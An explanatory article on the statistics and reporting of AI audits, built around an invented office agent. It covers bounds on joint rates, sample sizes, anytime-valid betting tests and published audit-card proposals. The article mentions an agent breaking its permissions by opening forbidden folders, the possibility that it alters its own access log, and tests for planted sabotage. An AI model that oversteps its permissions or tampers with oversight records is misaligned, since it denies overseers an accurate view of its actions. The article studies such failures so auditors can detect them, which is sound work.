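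An auditor may instead assign each part a probability, based on tests and everything else they know. The philosopher David Makinson described the difficulty of combining uncertain beliefs in 1965, in what is called the preface paradox. A writer who has carefully checked a book believes each statement in it, but also expects that it contains an error somewhere, and often admits this in the preface. These beliefs are easier to reconcile when they have probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, and can equal that sum if the premises are consistent and all necessary. If an auditor has 5% doubt about each of five parts, the doubts add up to 25%, so the probability that all five are true is at least 75%. It is at most 95%, and about 77%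 if the parts are independent.

A shared cause of failure moves the result towards 95%, because the parts then tend to be false together. But it makes safeguards that back each other up less reliable. Two safeguards that each fail 5% of the time will both fail 0.25% of the time if they are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they share a weakness. An auditor should find out whether the argument needs every part to hold or only one before deciding whether a shared cause strengthens or weakens the argument.

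Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this kind of arithmetic to one small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. To be 95% confident in the piece's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added the doubts. They also tried illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three claims supported by evidence. With the doubts about the reasoning included, the total doubt exceeded 100%, so adding the doubts gave no guaranteed minimum confidence in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication requires it, because adding the doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the components are related.

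The total doubt can be smaller if one piece of evidence can replace another. Suppose the conclusion about the office agent follows if either the access log or the file server's own record is accurate, and the auditor has 10% doubt about each. Adding these doubts gives 20%, but a refined rule described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy halves the weight of each premise in such a pair, which gives 10%. Barrett and colleagues likewise suggest that several different arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach.

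### The cost of testing the whole claim directly

Scoring every part in the same run avoids both the Fréchet bounds and any assumption about independence, but showing that failures are rare takes many runs. Suppose that an auditor wants to claim that an agent fails in any way in less than 1% of runs. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

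n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 runs without a single failure. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 runs, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 runs with none. A good agent can easily fall at this hurdle. One that fails in only 0.1% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 299 without a failure.

If the auditor can score every part of the claim in each run, 299 clean runs are enough, however many parts there are. Separate tests need more runs because the parts' failure rates could add up. Two parts need 299 clean runs each, or 598 in total, and ten parts need 300 each, or 3,000 in total. The tests must also use the same kind of request, or their failure rates can't be combined to support a claim about any one kind.

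The runs must be independent draws from the requests the claim covers. Repeating one request 299 times would give good evidence about that request but very little about others. The invented office agent falls far short of this standard, since it failed in at least one way in 50 of the 200 jointly scored runs.

### Tests chosen after seeing results

All of these guarantees assume that the auditor chose the tests, the standards and the number of runs without looking at the results. Suppose an auditor plans 299 runs, sees one failure and decides to extend the test to 473. If no more failures occur, the result satisfies the 473-run plan, which tolerates one failure. But an agent with a failure rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Rerunning a whole test until it passes is worse, because an agent that should pass 5% of the time will pass at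 least once in five independent attempts 23% of the time. The intersection-union test doesn't protect against this, because its overall error rate is only as good as its weakest test's.

Using the same data to choose a claim and to support it causes a similar problem. Suppose an auditor divides 200 permission runs equally among ten kinds of request, and the true breach rate is 10% for every kind. There is a 73% chance that at least one kind will have no breaches in its 20 runs. If the auditor then reported that the agent "never breaks its permissions on travel bookings", the result would probably be due to luck. The auditor can test that kind of request again in fresh runs, which is easy with a saved snapshot. Scoring two parts on the same runs is harmless if the auditor chose both parts in advance.

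Auditors often can't plan everything in advance, because they look for failures by following up on suspicious results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that developers often build test sets of only 10 to 50 cases this way. An auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value and stops as soon as it looks significant is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

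#### Betting against the system

Anytime-valid methods keep their error rates no matter how often someone looks at the results or when that person stops testing. Many of these methods use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

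In the simplest version by Zhou and colleagues, the office auditor could bet against the hypothesis that the agent stays within its permissions at least 85% of the time on every kind of request that makes up 5% or more of its work. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each breach doubles the stake, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the breach rate is exactly 15%, the expected multiplier is

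0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 1,

so the auditor can't expect to gain. With a lower breach rate, the auditor can expect to lose. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight breaches in 20 runs would bring it to about 25, and the auditor could then report a failure. The auditor may choose each kind of request in response to earlier results, but must draw the actual requests at random from within that kind.

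Zhou and colleagues also set out a rule for passing a system. The auditor chooses a budget, the number of requests within which the search should have found a weak spot if one exists. After that point, a second stake grows if the kinds of request the auditor picks as likely failures meet the standard. They prove that no anytime-valid test can pass a system before the budget runs out with a probability higher than the test's error rate.

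One experiment tested a tool that extracts social information from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive search concentrated on the weak categories and found failures to meet an 83% standard, which the average would have hidden. Another experiment used a simulated system with a planted weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could detect it after 15 to 25 observations, while strategies fixed in advance often missed it and passed the system.

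These methods restore the guarantee for finding a failure. A pass shows that this search stopped finding failures, but it shows that the system has no sizeable weak spot only if the search was good enough to find one. The results also cannot give an average rate, because the auditor deliberately picked difficult requests. The office auditor could use the method to show that breaches exceed 15% on some kind of request, but not to estimate the agent's overall breach rate.

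When testing an overall rate, the auditor can draw requests at random and still stop early, but the test then needs more runs without a breach. To show that the breach rate is below 15%, an ordinary test needs 19 such runs, while an anytime-valid bet that the rate is 8% needs 38. If every part has its own anytime-valid test, the proof of the intersection-union test still applies, so the auditor can stop testing different parts at different times.

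### Errors that no sample size removes

If the office auditor ran each test 20,000 times instead of 200, the widest range for the joint rate would shrink from 44–91% to about 54–86%. Unlimited runs would narrow it only to 55–85%. More runs of the same tests can't reduce the remaining 30 points, which come from the unknown relation between the two properties and from the allowed shifts.

| Remaining error | Why more runs don't help | What could reduce it |
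|---|---|---|
| Unknown relation between the parts | Separate tests never show both outcomes in one run | Scoring both parts in the same runs |
| Difference between the test and real use | Every run repeats the same test condition | A bridging test, or runs in realistic conditions |
| Mistakes by the scorer | The scorer can make the same mistake each time | Checking the scorer against known cases |
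| Different snapshots or variants | Each test gives a more precise rate for a different object | Testing both parts on one snapshot |
| Changes after the audit | The same record can precede a safe or a harmful future | Monitoring the system in use |

With 20,000 test runs and a measured breach rate of 10%, the 95% interval would be about 9.6% to 10.4%, well below the 18% from the realistic runs.

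## Writing the claim in the report

The auditor of the invented office agent now has to summarize many figures in a sentence for the company. If the auditor writes only "It completes its tasks and stays within its permissions", the company won't know which snapshot the auditor tested, under what conditions, or whether anyone checked both properties in the same run. The auditor can give these details in a form with five entries.

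| Entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, whether it describes overall rates or what happens in a single run, and any standard set before testing |
| Parts | One row per part, with the snapshot, test condition, dates, result and known direction of error |
| Joint result | "Measured", "bounded" or "not established", with figures for the first two |
| Reliance | Any part or assumption whose failure would undermine the evidence for another part |
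| End of validity | The changes after which the claim no longer applies |

Under "known direction of error", the auditor writes whether the test figure is probably higher or lower than it would be in real use. "None found" and "not tested" need separate entries, because readers tend to take a blank to mean that the figure is right.

The form is short because, as Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards*, new forms and checklists repeat work that goes into model and system cards, and evaluators have not widely adopted such documentation. An auditor who kept the five-field record for each test can copy most of the second entry from it.

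### The office agent's claim, written twice

Suppose first that the auditor scored both properties in the same runs. All entries are invented.

| Part | Snapshot and condition | Dates | Result | Known direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | May snapshot, empty memory, all tools on, a forbidden folder in every request | 25–29 May | 160 of 200 (80%) | Not tested |
| Stays within permissions | Same runs | 25–29 May | 180 of 200 (90%) | Too high: 82% on realistic requests, 78% after one earlier task |
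| Both | Same runs | 25–29 May | 150 of 200 (75%), measured | Probably too high |

The last entry needs an argument, because nobody scored completion in the realistic runs. Those runs contained 16 more breaches per 200 than the test. If the realistic details only add breaches and don't affect completion, the joint rate falls to 67% when all 16 occur in runs that would otherwise have passed on both, and stays at 75% when all 16 occur in runs that fail the task anyway. It can't rise under these assumptions, so the auditor can state the direction of the error without knowing its size.

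The full claim then reads:

> In tests on 25–29 May, fresh copies of the May snapshot completed the task and stayed within their permissions in 150 of 200 runs (75%; 95% interval 69% to 81%). Each copy had an empty memory and all its tools, and each request included a forbidden folder that would have made the work easier. The success rate is probably lower in the office. In separate tests, the agent broke its permissions on 18% of realistic requests and on 22% of requests that followed another office task, compared with 10% here. The permission result relies on the access log, and the auditor did not test whether the agent can alter it. This claim no longer applies if the company changes the tools, permissions list or memory settings, or if anyone replaces or updates the model.

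With separate tests only, the auditor has to write something else:

> In tests on 25–29 May, fresh copies of the May snapshot completed 160 of 200 requests that included a forbidden folder (80%). Other fresh copies stayed within their permissions on 180 of 200 requests of the same kind (90%), but the rate in the office is probably lower. The auditor scored no run for both properties. If completion in the office differs from the test by at most 5 percentage points and compliance by at most 10, the agent could complete the request and stay within its permissions in anywhere from 44% to 91% of runs. The permission result relies on the access log, and the auditor did not test whether the agent can alter it. This claim no longer applies if the company changes the tools, permissions list or memory settings, or if anyone replaces or updates the model.

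The second version is enough for a reader who wants the two overall rates, but a reader who wants to know what will happen to a single request mainly learns that the auditor should run another 200 tests.

The joint result in the second version is "bounded" because both tests used the same kind of request. The original tests used different kinds, so the auditor would write "not established" for their joint result and state which kind of request each rate was measured on.

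### What four published proposals require

*Audit Cards* covers the circumstances of an audit most thoroughly. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and report who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Of the 20 reports they examined, 18 discussed limitations, but only 7 specified the auditors' access or resources, and only 3 covered matters such as conflicts of interest or how the auditors were selected. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, which is the last entry in the form above.

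Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly the reports covered each topic, not how well the auditors had done the work, so a card can be complete even if the test was poor. A card can also be complete when the report claims that a system has both of two properties without supporting the combined claim, because the card's main items describe the evaluation as a whole and don't include how the results for two properties combine.

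Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which ends with a restricted claim, meaning the original claim narrowed to what the evidence supports. The auditor prints the original claim word for word next to the restricted one and explains the difference, so readers can see what the developer wanted to claim and how much of it was supported.

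The auditor also has to report:

- the property, how the auditor scored it, and whether a higher score is safer
- how the auditor built the test-like and deployment-like conditions
- the model version, date of access, sampling settings, tools, query budget and excluded cases
- the ED with its uncertainty, or a statement that nobody could estimate it
- which signs of a test changed the behaviour, and what share of the original test the auditor repeated under realistic conditions

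The auditor must also set any limit beforehand, such as "at most 15% of runs". Of the four proposals, TRACE helps most with the direction of error. However, it treats each property separately. This is right for measuring an ED but leaves the auditor with two restricted claims and no instructions for joining them.

#### A ledger with four verdicts

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) records each conclusion with its evidence, the boundary within which it holds, and one of four verdicts. "Supported" means that readers may rely on the claim within its boundary. "Unsupported" means that the evidence conflicts with the claim or that the test lacks a condition it needs to bear on the claim. "Unresolved" means that the experiment can't distinguish between the possible explanations, and "not evaluated" means that nobody ran an experiment.

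Alzahrani applied the ledger to an agent that contains no language model and divides money among ten assets in a simulated market. One component generates scenarios of future returns. It gives the component that chooses the investments three inputs: the scenarios, the average returns, and the covariances, which describe how returns move together. Alzahrani replaced these inputs with clean data, alone and in every combination, and measured the change in the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility.

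| What Alzahrani replaced | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Average returns only | +0.020 ± 0.206 |
| Scenarios only | +0.079 ± 0.066 |
| Average returns and scenarios | +0.221 ± 0.160 |

Replacing the covariances alone had no benefit. Someone who tested one repair at a time would have found one small gain and might have given up on repairing the average returns. In the joint test, the two repairs brought a clear improvement, more than twice the sum of the separate estimates.

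The ledger lists this result as two entries. "Repairing both improves on the original" is supported. "The two repairs achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects" is unresolved, because the interaction accounts for an estimated 55% of the total gain but the interval for that estimate includes zero. The experiment used only six paired simulations, and Alzahrani classes it as exploratory. An auditor of a conjunctive claim can separate the entries in the same way, since showing that two properties often occur together doesn't explain why they do.

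Alzahrani also treats a missing effect more carefully than most reports do. Giving the agent perfect information about the state of the market produced no detectable improvement, but a later component discarded most of that information, so Alzahrani calls its value "unresolved". The office audit could have the same problem. If the file server blocked the forbidden folder, 200 clean runs would show that the block works, but not whether the agent would stay out of the folder without it.

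The weak point of this scheme is the verdict "unsupported", which covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that the test could not measure. In Alzahrani's own ledger, it is the verdict both for the agent's failure to exploit the available information and for a safety check that doesn't measure the risk it is supposed to limit. A company would respond differently to these two findings, so the auditor should use separate words for them.

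#### Claims about every action

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) offers the word "contradicted" and focuses on records. Before anyone gives a verdict, the claim must specify a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the decision rule.

In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" from its agent. The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of a named policy. This is narrower than the firm's claim because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch in advance. The mail gateway delivered one email that has no approval in the authorisation server's complete log, which is enough to contradict the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log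 for the relevant hour, so the verdict is "undecidable", and the lost log becomes a separate finding about record-keeping.

Zhao proves that contradicting such a claim is much easier than supporting it. One confirmed exception contradicts it, but supporting it requires records that would have shown any violation. The agent's own log isn't enough, because the agent may not have logged every action. A digital signature doesn't solve this, since it shows only that nobody has altered the existing entries.

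The rule about missing records also applies to claims about rates, which make up most audit claims, although Zhao does not cover sampling. Suppose the access logs for 5 of the office agent's 200 runs are missing, and the other 195 contain 20 breaches. The breach rate is 10% if all the missing runs were clean and 12.5% if they were all breaches, and the auditor should report both figures. Zhao has not tested the method, but suggests doing so by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and checking whether auditors reach the right verdicts.

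| Proposal | What it adds to a report | What a conjunctive claim still needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues | Auditors, access, conflicts of interest, obsolescence | The joint result, and which part relies on which |
| TRACE, Vishwarupe and colleagues | Original and restricted wording, direction of error | The joint result, and which part relies on which |
| Four-verdict ledger, Alzahrani | A verdict and boundary for each claim, including joint ones | The direction of error, and a separate word for "contradicted" |
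| Auditable claims, Zhao | Records, their writers and a decision rule | Rates, sampling and behaviour outside the recorded period |

The proposals are compatible, so an auditor can use the restricted wording from TRACE, give the claim a verdict from the ledger, and attach an audit card. The first three proposals would still let an auditor join two supported parts of a claim with "and", so the form has a separate entry for the joint result.

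### One grade or separate verdicts

A verdict for every part makes a long report, and a single grade would be easier to use. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an audit's overall grade for independence should be the lowest of its grades on three scales from 0 to 3. The scales cover who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade describes the audit, not the system under test.

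An auditor appointed by a regulator (3) might check a system with that system's own model (0), using records the system wrote about itself (0). These scores average 1, but the grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone seeking an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness, so strength elsewhere can't make up for it.

They compared scoring rules across all 64 combinations of the three scales, using detection rates they assumed rather than measured. They judged each score against how well the audit catches the type of fault it is worst at catching. Averaging overrated the audit in 92.2% of combinations, taking the lowest value in 26.6%, and multiplying the three values in 15.6%. But multiplying underrated the audit more often, and unlike the lowest value, the product doesn't show which scale is weakest.

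Their results also show that audits with the same grade can differ widely. Audits with grade 1 catch and report anywhere from 0% to 51.6% of the faults they are worst at catching. An internal team that uses a different model and well-protected records reaches 51.6% with grade 1, while an audit with 2 on every scale gets grade 2 but reaches only 45.8%. The grades also depend on how the levels are divided, since splitting one level into two would change some grades even if the audits stayed the same. For these reasons, Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish the three values next to the grade.

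Liu (2026) argues in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that each property needs its own verdict. Liu trained small neural networks on simple control tasks, eight for each task, and extracted if-then rules describing each network's behaviour. The rule sets overlapped substantially, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about as often as chance would produce. Inferring shared behaviour from the overlap would have been wrong, and averaging the two measures would have hidden the low agreement. Liu therefore reports six properties separately and treats none as evidence for another.

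Even the weakest-element rule can be too generous for a conjunctive claim. Suppose the company wants the office agent to complete the task and stay within its permissions in at least 75% of test runs. The separate rates of 80% and 90% may each meet their own standards, in which case the rule would grade the claim as supported. But those rates allow a joint rate of 70% to 80%, so the joint claim is unresolved. The rule works only if the joint result counts as one of the elements. An auditor who wants a grade should therefore give the separate verdicts, including one for the joint result, and print the lowest verdict above them.

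### Readers who need one decision

A fair objection is that managers deciding whether their company should use the agent will skip the qualifications. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers have limited time and technical understanding and often read evaluation reports without going into the details.

The auditor can meet this need by separating the decision from the claim. A decision can be a plain yes or no even when the evidence isn't, as long as the company and the auditor agree beforehand what to do with an unresolved result. In the invented audit, the 200 realistic runs left open whether the agent meets the company's 15% limit on breaches. If the rule requires evidence that it does, the report can open like this:

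> The agent is not approved for work without a block on the forbidden folders. The auditor could not show that it breaks its permissions on at most 15% of tempting requests.

A manager who reads only those two sentences will make the right decision and know the reason for it.

A qualification also has to appear at the top if leaving it out would change the reader's decision. Suppose the agent had passed only when it started with an empty memory. The company would need to know that before letting the agent keep its notes, so "approved if its memory is cleared before each request" belongs in the first line. The sampling settings wouldn't change the decision, so they can stay in the table.

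Reuel and colleagues built a similar arrangement into their system, which shows the same record in a research view and a policy view. This is better than writing two reports because a correction to the record can reach both audiences. Someone still has to choose correctly what the shorter view leaves out.

### Faults that a reader can spot

A reader without access to the system can still find several faults from the wording alone. The quotations in this table are invented.

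| Wording | What may be wrong | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "The model completed 90% of tasks and gave no help with weapons" | "The model" covers two snapshots or variants | Which snapshot produced each result? |
| "We found no evidence of sabotage" | The test would have missed it | How often does the test catch planted sabotage, and how often does it raise a false alarm? |
| "The agent does its work without breaking the rules" | The auditor has two separate rates and no joint result | Did anyone score both in the same runs? |
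| "The agent breaks its permissions in 10% of runs" | The rate is higher or lower in use | In which direction does the test probably err, and how do you know? |
| "Outside experts evaluated the system" | The experts had little access or reached no conclusion | Who were they, what did they test and what did they conclude? |
| "The detector scored 0.65 overall" | The average hides weak areas, or a trivial method does as well | What are the separate scores, and what would a trivial method get? |

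The first fault is hard to avoid when records are incomplete. Reuel and colleagues analysed about 100,000 published results and found the same model under labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" (a dated version) and "OpenAI GPT-4". In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the groups. Some of these differences may come from settings or versions, and readers often can't tell which.

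"No evidence of" correctly describes many results, including the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but a summary that shortens it to "does not" is misleading. False alarms matter because a test that flags everything catches all planted sabotage. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing the detection and false-alarm rates together wherever someone has measured them.

They also recommend stating whether each record is complete. They cite measurements from a company that runs verification software, in which 74 web addresses returned exactly the maximum number of bytes the software could read. The software could record a correct digital fingerprint for such a page that might cover only the beginning. Likewise, if the office agent's access log stops at a size limit, a clean log doesn't show what happened afterwards.

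On unnamed testers, *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. Zhao gives an example of the last fault from a tool that looks for agents with more access than their task needs. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, where 1 is perfect, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A method that flagged every agent scored 0.601.

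### Showing the audit's own procedure

Careful wording can't reveal a fault in the test software. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five such faults in its own study, none of which a reader could have detected from the published numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang were checking five safety benchmarks on two open-weight models by editing the questions. Changing a question's format should not change a model's answer, but some changes to the question's meaning should.

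1. Some edits never reached the model. The team had updated one part of the code to change the answer labels, but the scoring code built its own prompts in another file. For two benchmarks, 100% of the prompts with supposedly changed labels were identical to the originals. The model would have looked perfectly stable.
2. The software couldn't read most of the answers. On one benchmark, it extracted an answer from 44% of one model's outputs and counted the other 56% as wrong.
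3. The scoring didn't follow the benchmark's method. In one case, the software asked only for the model's most probable next words. When the permitted answers weren't among them, every option received the same score and the measured effect fell to exactly zero.
4. The uncertainty calculation treated each original question and its edited version as unrelated, which made the intervals too wide.
5. The measure rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a benchmark for social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the group in the question changes, but the team's measure gave higher scores to models that changed their answers.

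Li and colleagues introduced the zero-effect error while fixing the first fault. They noticed it only because they inspected the individual values after a rerun. An auditor who fixed the first fault and republished without this check would have replaced one wrong result with another, and mentioning the fix would have made the report look more trustworthy.

The team responded with six checks that a result must pass to count as confirmed. These include whether the edits reached the model, whether the software could read the answers, and whether someone inspected the output after each repair. Of the team's ten combinations of model and benchmark, three were ineligible, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check and two were exploratory. None could have been confirmed, because the team had proposed two of the six checks but not yet carried them out. The study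 shows that a competent team can make all five mistakes in one project, but it covers only one team's code and doesn't show how common these mistakes are elsewhere.

A fault in a check can also leave the results looking good. When Alzahrani bypassed the check on the investment agent's scenarios, the agent's worst loss was smaller than in any other attack test. Nothing in the results showed that the check had stopped working, so a report has to state separately that each check ran.

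Sometimes an auditor finds a fault but can't measure its effect, perhaps because nobody can reconstruct the original settings. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, records whether each of 15 faults occurred and keeps that record separate from any estimate of the fault's effect. In the form for a conjunctive claim, the auditor can write "fault found, effect unknown" in the entry for direction of error, so that the report still includes a fault whose effect wasn't measured.

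For the office agent, the auditor should publish the number of runs in which the forbidden folder was present, the number of runs the scorer could read, a few complete transcripts for each outcome, and every change made to the test software after the first results. In an invented example, a script failed to create the folder in 60 of the 200 permission runs. The agent had no folder to open in those runs, so all 20 breaches came from the other 140. The breach rate was therefore 14%, rather than the 10% calculated from all 200 runs.
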